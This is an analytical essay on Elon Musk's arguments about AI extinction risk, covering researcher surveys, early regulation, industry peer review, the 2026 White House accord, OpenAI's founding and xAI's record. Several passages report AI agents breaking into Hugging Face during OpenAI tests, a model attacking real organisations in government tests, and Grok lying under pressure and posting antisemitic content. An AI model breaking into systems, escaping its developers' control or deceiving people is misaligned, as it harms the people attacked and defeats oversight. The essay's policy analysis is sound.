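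The same process makes other researchers look calm. People who think AI will do great good are more likely to want to build it, and someone who thinks it could kill everyone may refuse to. Musk's critics therefore can't assume that people who build AI are calm simply because of what they have seen, and Musk can't assume that safety researchers are alarmed simply for that reason. The effect is harder to judge at the frontier laboratories, because they attract people who expect AI to be extremely powerful. Some of those people are enthusiasts, and others joined because they were afraid.

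Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in Grace's 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate the worry. Roughly 40 percent of those who answered gave extinction a chance of 10 percent or more. If people with that opinion were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share among everyone invited would be about 25 percent. That is substantially lower, but still more than the fringe that Etzioni described.

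Financial interest is harder to correct for. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, which gives them a reason to believe both that AI will be powerful and that their employer can handle it. This could explain why researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much. Those researchers may also be right, and a survey can't show which explanation is correct. When employees ask the government to be ready to slow their own industry, they are at least taking a position that their shares wouldn't lead us to expect.

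None of these surveys can show whether access itself causes worry. That would require questioning the same researchers before they joined a frontier laboratory and again a year or two later, and comparing them with similar people who stayed outside. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did change their minds, but the reasons they gave didn't depend on access.

The surveys therefore give some support to Musk's argument from access when it comes to the speed of AI progress, but very little when it comes to the danger. Specialists predicted progress somewhat better than skilled outsiders did, and laboratory staff expect more progress than academics do. But most people who have seen the research are not extremely afraid, although Musk predicted that they would be.

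Machine-learning researchers don't think the danger is negligible either, which matters for the argument from trust. An outsider who defers to them can't share the certainty Musk expressed to the governors, or accept Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century. Even if wording and selection had inflated the researchers' median of 5 percent a hundredfold, the corrected figure would still be 5,000 times Ng's.

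## The case for regulating AI before harm occurs

An outsider who takes the researchers' 5 percent seriously still has to decide what governments should do about it, and when. Musk told the US governors in July 2017 that AI was "a rare case" in which they should regulate early. According to e-Discovery Team's transcript, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Governments usually regulate a technology only after it has hurt people many times, and companies' opposition makes this take years.
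2. We can tolerate that when the harm falls on some people, because society survives and can write better rules.
3. AI could end civilisation, and then nobody would be left to write them.
4. Companies won't slow down alone, because their rivals would overtake them.
5. So a public body has to act before the harm.

Musk was making an exception for AI. Michelle Rindels reports in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* that he had argued earlier in the same session for cleaning up regulations so that they don't choke innovation. He told the governors that being regulated was "irksome" and that he was against too much regulation.

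### Planes, cars and drugs

Musk said that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had harmed "certain sets of people within society" but not society as a whole. He also asked whether anyone would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners when profits were down.

These examples mostly fit his account of how regulation happens. In 1937 about 100 Americans died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had used a poisonous solvent and had not tested it for safety. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people on board. Federal safety standards for cars came in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads.

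But once such an agency exists, it can act before a new product hurts anyone. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs for the US government, refused to approve thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey knew what evidence to ask for because doctors had long experience of drugs that poison patients. In 2017 nobody had such experience of superintelligence, so Musk's comparisons show why a regulator is useful but also why an AI regulator would have struggled.

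Genetic engineering is a closer precedent, though Musk didn't mention it. In 1974, biologists who had learned to move genes between organisms asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. They discussed safeguards at Asilomar in California in 1975, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976, before the research was known to have hurt anyone. Officials relaxed the rules when the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared, and by 1978 scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin. So governments can act before a disaster without permanently blocking a technology. Regulation was easier in this case because the scientists had asked for limits, and most of them depended on public money rather than on beating a rival company.

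### Why companies might not slow down alone

Musk told the governors that if your competitor is building an AI and you aren't, "they will crush you". He said shareholders would ask why their company wasn't going faster, and that a regulator could solve this by making every company pause at once.

In July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories made the same argument in their petition to the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that two laboratories can each race or slow down:

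- If both slow down, each gets 3 points.
- If both race, each gets 1 point.
- If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets 0.

Racing always earns one more point than slowing down, so both race and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get if both slowed down. If a government fines every racer 2 points, slowing down earns one more point than racing, so both slow down.

These numbers assume that a laboratory gains by racing alone. But if the race could kill everyone, the winner would die too. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2 points. A laboratory that expects its rival to slow down will now do the same, since 3 is better than 2, but one that expects its rival to race will still race. In this version, the laboratories need proof that the others are slowing down more than they need a fine. Experts whom Nolan interviewed said that the laboratories wanted both a neutral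 party to verify a slowdown and the same rules for everyone.

Musk also overstated his premise. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. No regulator required the pause, and its rivals didn't crush the company. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. A company can evidently survive a short, partial pause, though perhaps not a long one.

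If companies can't slow down alone, though, perhaps countries can't either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In 2017 Musk had addressed only an easier objection, that regulated companies might move abroad. He answered that they would "squawk" but stay, as the aircraft maker Boeing had. His answer doesn't help if an unregulated company abroad overtakes the ones that stay.

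Bessent's objection is good if the main danger is what China would do with powerful AI, but much weaker if the danger is that nobody can control the system, because building it first would not protect against that.

### What Musk asked for

When Arizona governor Doug Ducey asked what governors should do, Musk told him to start by finding out what was happening in the field. On a call with Tesla's investors in August 2017, he explained that "insight is different from oversight" and that the government should understand what was going on before it chose any rules (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). He said he didn't want to stop the development of AI, which he thought would bring great benefits. At SXSW in March 2018, he asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight", as Preliasco reports.

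This proposal was more modest than the one his critics had attacked. Rodney Brooks had told his audience at MIT, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." That system was already on public roads, and a driver in Florida had died using it in 2016. Officials could count its crashes, but they had no way to measure the danger of a superintelligence that didn't exist.

Governments can regulate both, and Musk accepted that transport agencies should regulate his cars. Brooks's harder question was what behaviour a law about dangerous AI would cover. If the governors had written one that summer, they would probably have had programs like AlphaGo in mind. Google's researchers had published the transformer only a month earlier, and few people outside the field had heard of it. The law might well have missed the language models that caused the trouble in 2026. But officials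 who visited the laboratories every year would have seen those models coming. Brooks's objection is therefore a strong argument against writing rules early, but a weak one against having officials follow the research from an early stage.

Other speakers at the MIT event thought the field was too young for either. Axios quotes Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, as saying of the dystopian fears, "That's not what is really going on." Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." Pratt was right about 2017, but Brady was making a prediction and gave no reason to believe it. In July 2026, OpenAI wasn't in charge of its agents for several days. Hugging Face detected and contained their intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

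In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating technology. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. By July 2026, according to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A government would have risked far less by slowing AI down in 2017.

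Early rules could also delay the benefits of AI. Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year and that a rule delays this by one year. If extinction would kill eight billion people, the rule is worth having as long as it cuts the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. This test is too easy, because almost any rule would pass if we merely assume that it helps a little. A bad rule could fail to help, or make things worse by giving the lead to a less careful developer. Someone who wants a particular rule therefore has to show how it would make a disaster less likely, not just how bad the disaster would be.

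### Whether the danger has to be near

Musk wanted the governors to act "pronto", and he expected advanced AI soon. Someone who expects it much later can still accept most of his argument.

How much warning people will get matters more than the date of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is eighty years away but will follow the first sign of trouble within a week, a government that waits for that sign will act too late. If it is only five years away but two years of increasingly serious accidents will come first, a government that can write and enforce good rules within a year can wait until the accidents begin.

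The argument for regulating AI before harm occurs depends on the harm being irreversible and on the warning period being shorter than the time a government takes to respond. It doesn't depend on advanced AI arriving soon. Musk had a reason to expect little warning, since he thought human-level AI would become superintelligent almost at once. Someone who expects slower progress, as many researchers did, has less reason to regulate before anything goes wrong.

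When AI will become dangerous affects when a government should start preparing. If a government needs ten years to build a competent agency and knows the danger is eighty years off, it can wait for decades. But nobody knows the date, and a small group of officials who study the field costs very little. Long timelines are therefore a better reason to delay binding rules than to delay gaining insight into AI, which Musk wanted governments to do first.

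Events in 2026 are some evidence against Musk's claim that governments respond only after many years. By the end of July, the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two best models for several weeks, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. None of the three models had caused a disaster. But Nolan says these restrictions had few rules and little transparency, as one would expect from a government that had not spent the previous nine years preparing.

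### The pause letter and the California bill

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Musk, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key companies. If the companies didn't agree to it quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium.

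The proposed pause followed Musk's reasoning about competition, since everyone would stop together. Brooks's question also applied to it, because the signers wanted to stop systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but, as Fortune (2023) noted, didn't define power. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Competition would explain this, but so would a simpler reason, that the companies didn't think their next models were dangerous.

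California's legislature tried a more precise definition in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. In August Musk, who by then owned an AI company that the bill might have covered, wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He pointed out that he had long called for AI regulation.

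The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill might give people a false sense of security. He had a point, because much of the progress of the next two years came from reasoning models, whose gains came only partly from size. But a size limit lets developers check before training starts whether the law will apply, which is harder if the law covers "dangerous" models and people disagree about which models those are.

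In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This comes closer to giving governments the insight Musk wanted them to get first.

### Letting rivals inspect each other

By July 2026 Musk had come to prefer that AI companies, rather than the government, do most of the checking. He told *The Economist* that the leading companies should talk every few weeks about safety and give their competitors a week or two to examine each new model before its release. The government would step in only if a company wasn't dealing with a flagged problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk thought it "quite difficult" for an official without deep technical knowledge to judge whether a model was ready.

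In 2017 Musk wanted companies to wait until "the regulators are convinced that it is safe to proceed". Officials knew even less about AI then, and he wanted them to learn about it. Some governments have since hired people who understand it. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that Claude Mythos 5 would attack real people and organisations, which is the sort of thing an inspector should find out. But the tests also allowed those attacks to happen, so employing experts doesn't guarantee that an inspector's tests are safe.

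Musk had also become more fatalistic. In 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, an account of the same interview, he says that the advance of AI looks unstoppable and that he couldn't stop it even if he wanted to. Still, he hadn't given up on public oversight. Earlier that month Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. The body's reviews would be voluntary but could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reports that Musk endorsed the idea.

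He explained his own plan more fully at the All-In Summit in September. Every company has a "test harness", a set of tests for whether a model will help build weapons or deceive people, and he wanted each company to run its tests on the others' models. The News International's *Elon Musk's bold AI safety idea* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies would no longer be grading their own homework. If a company refused to fix a problem, its rivals could tell the public, and it would face "enormous" legal liability if it released the model anyway.

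The plan can catch flaws that a single company would miss. If each company's tests miss a certain flaw 40 percent of the time, and five companies test independently, all five will miss it only about 1 percent of the time. The benefit shrinks if the companies use similar tests, which may well happen because they hire the same people and read the same papers. Even then, outside tests help, because a model is most likely to have learned to pass its own developer's tests.

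The rivals' motives are a bigger problem. A company gains when a competitor's release is delayed, so it has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. Or the companies may learn to go easy on one another, because each will have its own models reviewed in turn. They may also fear that rivals will use the access to copy their models. Musk answers that the access logs would show such copying (李, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*).

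In the same interview he compared his plan to the ratings that Hollywood adopted to keep the government from censoring films. By his own reasoning in 2017, the comparison is wrong, because a badly rated film upsets some families and the industry can then correct the rating. Liability has the same weakness, since a company pays only after the harm, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

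Musk wanted China to take part too. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that experts thought the two governments were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal when their leaders met the following week. Even American companies had not gone as far as he proposed. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already shared information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they didn't share unreleased models, and Musk's company wasn't a member.

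### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Musk and executives from five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The White House set dates for them in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies' commitments were rather different from what Musk had proposed two weeks before the signing.

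| | Musk's peer review | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Rival companies | The company's own staff, an outside auditor and a committee of its board |
| What they check | The model | Whether the company's controls on its models work |
| When | Before release | During training and after release |
| If they find a problem | Rivals can warn the public, and the government may step in | The board committee makes sure the company fixes it |
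| Starting date | "Immediately" | Auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is a fairly concrete answer to Brooks's question about what to regulate. The companies agreed to watch for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to keep their models from breaking into other systems. The last risk was already known, because three of the signatories had recently reported such incidents. To that extent, the accord is the kind of regulation Musk said we normally get, which responds to things that have already gone wrong.

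It also covers models that are never meant for release, which Musk's peer review would miss. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no rival would have examined it under his plan. The attack happened during a test, so having several more companies test every new model would create more chances for such accidents. Controls during training would at least apply early enough to address this risk.

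However, the accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Three weeks earlier, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had complained that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that opposes legally required audits may not let a voluntary one delay an important release.

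If Musk was right about competition, the accord will be tested when one of the companies has to choose between fixing a problem and keeping up with its rivals. A fine could change that choice, but the accord includes none. Proof that the other companies were also being careful might change it too, but each company's auditors report to its own board, and its rivals don't see the findings.

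## Whether building AI undermines the warnings

Musk signed the White House accord as the head of SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok and is trying to build superintelligence. He has warned about advanced AI since 2014, and for most of that time he has also funded AI research, hired researchers or owned a company that does such research. Some critics conclude that he can't be sincere. Others think he may be sincere, but that his conduct gives everyone else a reason to ignore his warnings.

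### What he built

Musk told Zuckerberg's dinner guests that AI was dangerous, and within weeks he asked LeCun for researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced his $10 million gift for safety research, and by that summer he was planning an AI laboratory.

The suggestion came from Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk called this "Probably worth a conversation". A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." *OpenAI Email Archives (from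 Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails, many of which became public because Musk later sued Altman.

OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit. Musk wanted it to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He gave $38 million over several years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also took part in the work, and told Altman in a September 2016 interview, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, that he spent about half a day at OpenAI most weeks.

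At an AI conference in January 2017, someone asked Musk how society could live alongside superintelligence, and he said people needed a direct connection between their brains and their machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company to build one, with $100 million in funding, as Metz reports. Musk had told Altman that phones and computers already give people a digital extension of themselves, but that the link to it is very slow. With a fast link, he said, people could merge with AI, which would solve the control problem "because we are the AI, collectively". He still described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" in court in April 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

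A faster link between brain and computer would let people give instructions and read answers more quickly, but it wouldn't determine the machine's goals. If the machine thought far faster than its owner, waiting for the owner would slow it down, and a machine with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to stop waiting. Neuralink could help people keep up with AI that remains a tool, but it's much harder to see how it would let them control a superintelligence.

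Musk's time at OpenAI ended in a fight over who would run it. OpenAI's own timeline (OpenAI, 2024) is a litigant's account, but it includes emails and a company registration. By 2017 the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and all of them, including Musk, agreed to set up a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, full control and the job of chief executive, though he said he would give up control later. In September he registered a company for the purpose. The others turned him down. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and told him it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

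He left the board in February 2018. The public explanation was that he wanted to avoid conflicts with Tesla's work on AI (Huddleston, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*). This seems to have been true but incomplete.

Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023 with 11 researchers, according to Quartz. Later that month he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause. The company began as a public-benefit corporation, which commits a business to a public purpose as well as profit, but had given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion. In May Musk announced that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and sell its products under the name SpaceXAI. At the same time, SpaceX was giving Anthropic, a direct rival, access to its Colossus supercomputer, according to Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate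 Company*.

### Pinker and the self-driving cars

In February 2018, Steven Pinker raised a simple version of the objection, taunting Musk that he would stop building self-driving cars if he took the threat seriously. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments*, quotes Pinker calling these cars the first kind of advanced AI we were going to see and saying that Musk evidently wasn't worried about them deciding to mow people down in parks. Musk answered that a car is only narrow AI.

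Musk was right about the cars, because Pinker's argument works only against someone who thinks all advanced AI threatens civilisation, and Musk had usually warned about superintelligence. Morris called Pinker's remark "deeply silly".

But Tesla also employed AI researchers and bought a great deal of computing power, both of which are useful for general AI. Morris granted that Tesla's driving software might contribute something to it. Musk expected much more. At the start of the same month, he had forwarded an email to OpenAI's leaders suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that the car business would pay for the research. OpenAI quotes his comment that this was "exactly right", because no other path could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". It also says that when he left, he was planning to build a competing AGI inside Tesla. Pinker was therefore right to ask what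 Tesla was doing, although he picked the wrong product.

### Watching the laboratories and spreading the power

Musk's earliest reason for putting money into AI was that an investor can see what a laboratory is doing. This is a fairly good defence of his $5 million stake in DeepMind, which was tiny beside what Google soon paid for the company and probably didn't speed up the research much. But it can't justify founding a laboratory, because that is a very expensive way to monitor other laboratories.

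Musk had a different reason for creating OpenAI. In April 2016, after a journalist asked him to respond to Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical", he told an aide that it was wise to be cautious and to make sure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He added, "That is why we created OpenAI." That September, he told Altman that a dictator could steal powerful AI even from a well-meaning owner. He also said he was more worried that someone would misuse AI than that it would develop a will of its own "right off the bat". In the *Vanity Fair* article that pbokelly excerpts, he compared the owner to a Roman emperor, who might be Marcus Aurelius or Caligula.

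Having several laboratories gives some protection against a tyrant like Caligula, because no single owner can dominate the rest. So founding OpenAI makes sense as an answer to the danger Musk described to Altman, but, like sharing the technology, it could have made an accident more likely.

In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the published emails, warned Musk that giving AI research away might "increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that they would share less as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but not necessarily that everyone should have the science, and Musk answered "Yup."

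Sutskever's plan dealt with the correspondent's worry by keeping dangerous knowledge inside OpenAI. But then OpenAI would have the concentrated power that its founders wanted to keep from Google, and outsiders would have to trust them to share the benefits. Musk's demand for control in 2017 is even harder to reconcile with his reason for starting the laboratory.

### The argument for building first

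Altman's email of May 2015 contains most of an argument that Musk has relied on ever since. Its premises are:

- Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we take part.
- The outcome depends heavily on who builds it first.
- We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
- By joining the race, we don't add more danger than our care removes.

The first premise, that "somebody will build it", was plausible in 2015, but it leaves open when. Musk thought it could be very soon. In February 2016 he wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10 percent. Sutskever, who knew the research far better, answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Musk also wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be good advice for a carmaker,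 but in a race to build something dangerous, it makes each company move faster than its rivals' real progress requires, and the rivals then speed up too.

The last premise is the one people most often leave out, and a small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a single laboratory is on course to build superintelligence, with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful newcomer, whose own chance of causing one would be 10 percent, joins and has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 17.5 percent:

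¼ × 10% + ¾ × 20% = 17.5%

But both laboratories may test less when they are racing a close rival. If this adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the total risk becomes 22.5 percent, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. Even though the newcomer is twice as careful as its rival, it lowers the total risk only if the race adds less than 2.5 points.

In 2015 Google was well ahead of everyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that it had all the money, all the computers and all the talent. OpenAI became a serious competitor to Google, and Musk wanted it to move with "a high sense of urgency". Someone who fears one company's monopoly most can still think that creating that competitor was justified. Stuart Russell, who testified at the trial, said that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to Jamaica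 Gleaner (2026).

Every competitor can use the same argument. Altman used it against Google, and Musk used it against DeepMind and later OpenAI. The US Treasury secretary uses a version of it against China. Each new entrant also strengthens the argument for the next, which can point to one more company that will build the technology anyway.

The argument could still be right for at most one laboratory, the one that really is the most careful, but every laboratory would probably believe it was that one. An outsider should therefore judge a laboratory by how it behaves rather than by how careful it thinks it is.

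### How careful xAI has been

xAI's behaviour gives little support for the idea that Musk's company is the careful one. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one about six weeks later. That August it also published a risk management framework, which set numerical limits for releasing a model. One limit concerned a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. A model could pass as long as it was dishonest less than half the time, and Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43 percent. Publishing a number is better than promising to be careful, because outsiders can check it, but a limit this loose would stop very few models.

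The Future of Life Institute, which had received Musk's $10 million ten years earlier, gave xAI a D for safety in July 2025. xAI scored below its main American rivals, but even the best grade, Anthropic's, was only a C+, and the institute thought no company had a good plan for controlling superintelligence. These grades are more than a year old and depend partly on what companies choose to publish, so a secretive company could score worse than it deserves.

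Grok's public behaviour has been bad in ways that don't depend on a grading scheme. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says that Grok's antisemitic answers and sexualised images have overshadowed xAI's technical progress. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) says that Grok has made explicit images of children.

In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts, some praising Hitler, which are a good example of what Musk had warned about. xAI blamed instructions that told Grok, among other things, not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which came from extremists. Presumably nobody at xAI wanted this result, but they had left something they cared about out of the instructions. People noticed within hours and xAI corrected it, so this was nowhere near a loss of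 control. Still, a company that wants to be first because it is careful should be better than its rivals at avoiding such mistakes.

Musk's support for openness has also had limits. xAI asked a court to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they train their models on. The court refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision. The law has little to do with extinction, and a company can have honest objections to revealing its data. But it would give officials a little of the insight into AI that Musk told the governors in 2017 they needed first.

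### What the lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, saying they had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business that made them rich. He wanted the court to remove both men and make OpenAI and its investor Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. The judge told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, but Musk's motives came up constantly.

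According to Axios, Musk testified that AI could end up "killing us all" unless people who wanted to profit from it had no control over it. He later acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. Either the profit motive makes xAI dangerous too, or profit and safety are compatible and he loses his main safety complaint about OpenAI's change of structure. His position is harder to defend because he suggested by email in November 2015, before OpenAI opened, that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would "probably" be better.

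OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Through hours of questions, he implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" The document is usually called a system card, so his confusion may have been real. But xAI calls its own version a model card, and Musk was accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety without showing that he knew what the company did about it.

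On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal, and wrote that the only question was when the theft had happened, as The Decoder (2026) reports. The verdict is therefore no evidence about anyone's motives, but the emails are, because they were written years before any of the writers expected a trial.

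### Insincerity, self-interest and inconsistency

People who object that Musk built what he warned about may be accusing him of not believing his warnings, of profiting from them, or of acting against them. Any one of these charges could be true without the others.

In *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, Clancy (2017) accused Musk of insincerity, writing that "Musk doth protest too much", since both Tesla and SpaceX depended on machine learning. Musk's emails count against this charge. In February 2016, in a message about salaries that he had no reason to expect the public would read, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. If his worry were only a show for the public, he wouldn't have needed to keep it up in private. But he was also trying to motivate his co-founders, and some of that stress may have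 been a competitor's ordinary fear of losing.

If Musk were insincere, his alarm would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because he would sound alarmed either way. The argument from trust would then fail, at least in Musk's case. The argument about accidents would be unaffected, because anyone can examine it without knowing what Musk believes.

Self-interest is easier to establish. When Musk signed the pause letter, xAI was a few weeks old and had no model. A six-month halt on going beyond GPT-4 would not have slowed xAI and would have given it time to catch up. Warnings about OpenAI's greed also help xAI as a competitor. But Musk had been giving similar warnings about AI since 2014, when he owned no AI company, and in 2024 he supported a California bill that might have covered xAI. His interests explain the timing and targets of some of his warnings better than they explain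 why he began. They give outsiders a reason to check his claims, particularly those about rivals, but don't make his claims false.

Most people who raise this objection are accusing Musk of inconsistency. A driver who warns everyone that a bridge is about to collapse and then drives across it hasn't changed the bridge's strength. But if we believed him only because he had inspected it, we now have a reason to think the inspection didn't worry him much. Musk asked people to trust his alarm because he had seen the research, so his decision to build the technology weakens that appeal in the same way, though it doesn't affect arguments that don't depend on what he saw.

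Musk may also be building AI because he takes risks other people wouldn't. He told Altman in 2016 that when he founded SpaceX, he put its odds of success below 10 percent and accepted that he would probably lose everything. He said he felt fear "quite strongly" but found fatalism helpful: "If you just accept the probabilities, then that diminishes fear." So he might build AI even while thinking it very dangerous, and his doing so is weaker evidence that he privately thinks it's safe than it would be for a cautious person. But with SpaceX he was mostly risking his own money, while the dangers he warns about in AI would also fall on other people.

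Whether Musk is inconsistent depends on the argument for building first. If someone else would certainly build superintelligence, and Musk would build it more safely, he can warn against it and build it without contradicting himself. His critics should challenge those premises, and Grok's record is better evidence for their case than his ownership of an AI company.

### His position in 2026

Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that the risk of a catastrophic outcome was not zero. He also said that people should reduce the risks as far as they could, and that they might meanwhile enjoy an "age of amazing abundance". SmokingJoe, who summarises the interview, adds that Musk had earlier put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. That is two to four times the machine-learning researchers' median of 5 percent, though their survey asked about a narrower set of outcomes.

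His tone has become lighter. At the All-In Summit in September, he answered a question about the threat from AI by joking that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. In a podcast at the start of December, he again said that the chance of a superintelligence killing all or nearly all of us was not zero, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Listeners can learn little from "not zero" about the size of the risk, since it could mean 20 percent or Andrew Ng's one in 10 million.

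Even if Musk is right that he couldn't stop AI by himself, that doesn't make its progress unstoppable, as he calls it. He owns one of the handful of companies that would have to agree to a pause. Each of the others could also say that it can't stop AI alone, but if they all treat progress as unstoppable, it will continue.

In August Musk gave a new reason for building first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, describes a report in *The Information* about a staff meeting at Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. Musk told employees that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore thinks this makes "zero sense", because if nobody can control the result, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

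Who builds advanced AI can matter if something the builder does lasts after control is gone. Musk had suggested as much in court in April, when he compared advanced AI to a very smart child. He said you can't control the child once it grows up, but you can instil values such as honesty and integrity. On this view, whoever builds the first superintelligence chooses its character, which is a good reason to care who builds it. That makes it less clear why SpaceX would rent its supercomputer to Anthropic, unless Musk also trusts Anthropic with that choice or needs the money more than he needs to be first.

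The comparison with a child leaves out the hardest part. A child already has human feelings and can learn what honesty means from a few examples, but developers have to produce all of that by training, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. When Savitt suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, Musk replied that reading such material doesn't make a person racist or sexist. That is true of people, who bring other values to what they read, but a language model gets most of its habits from the text it is trained on and the training that follows.

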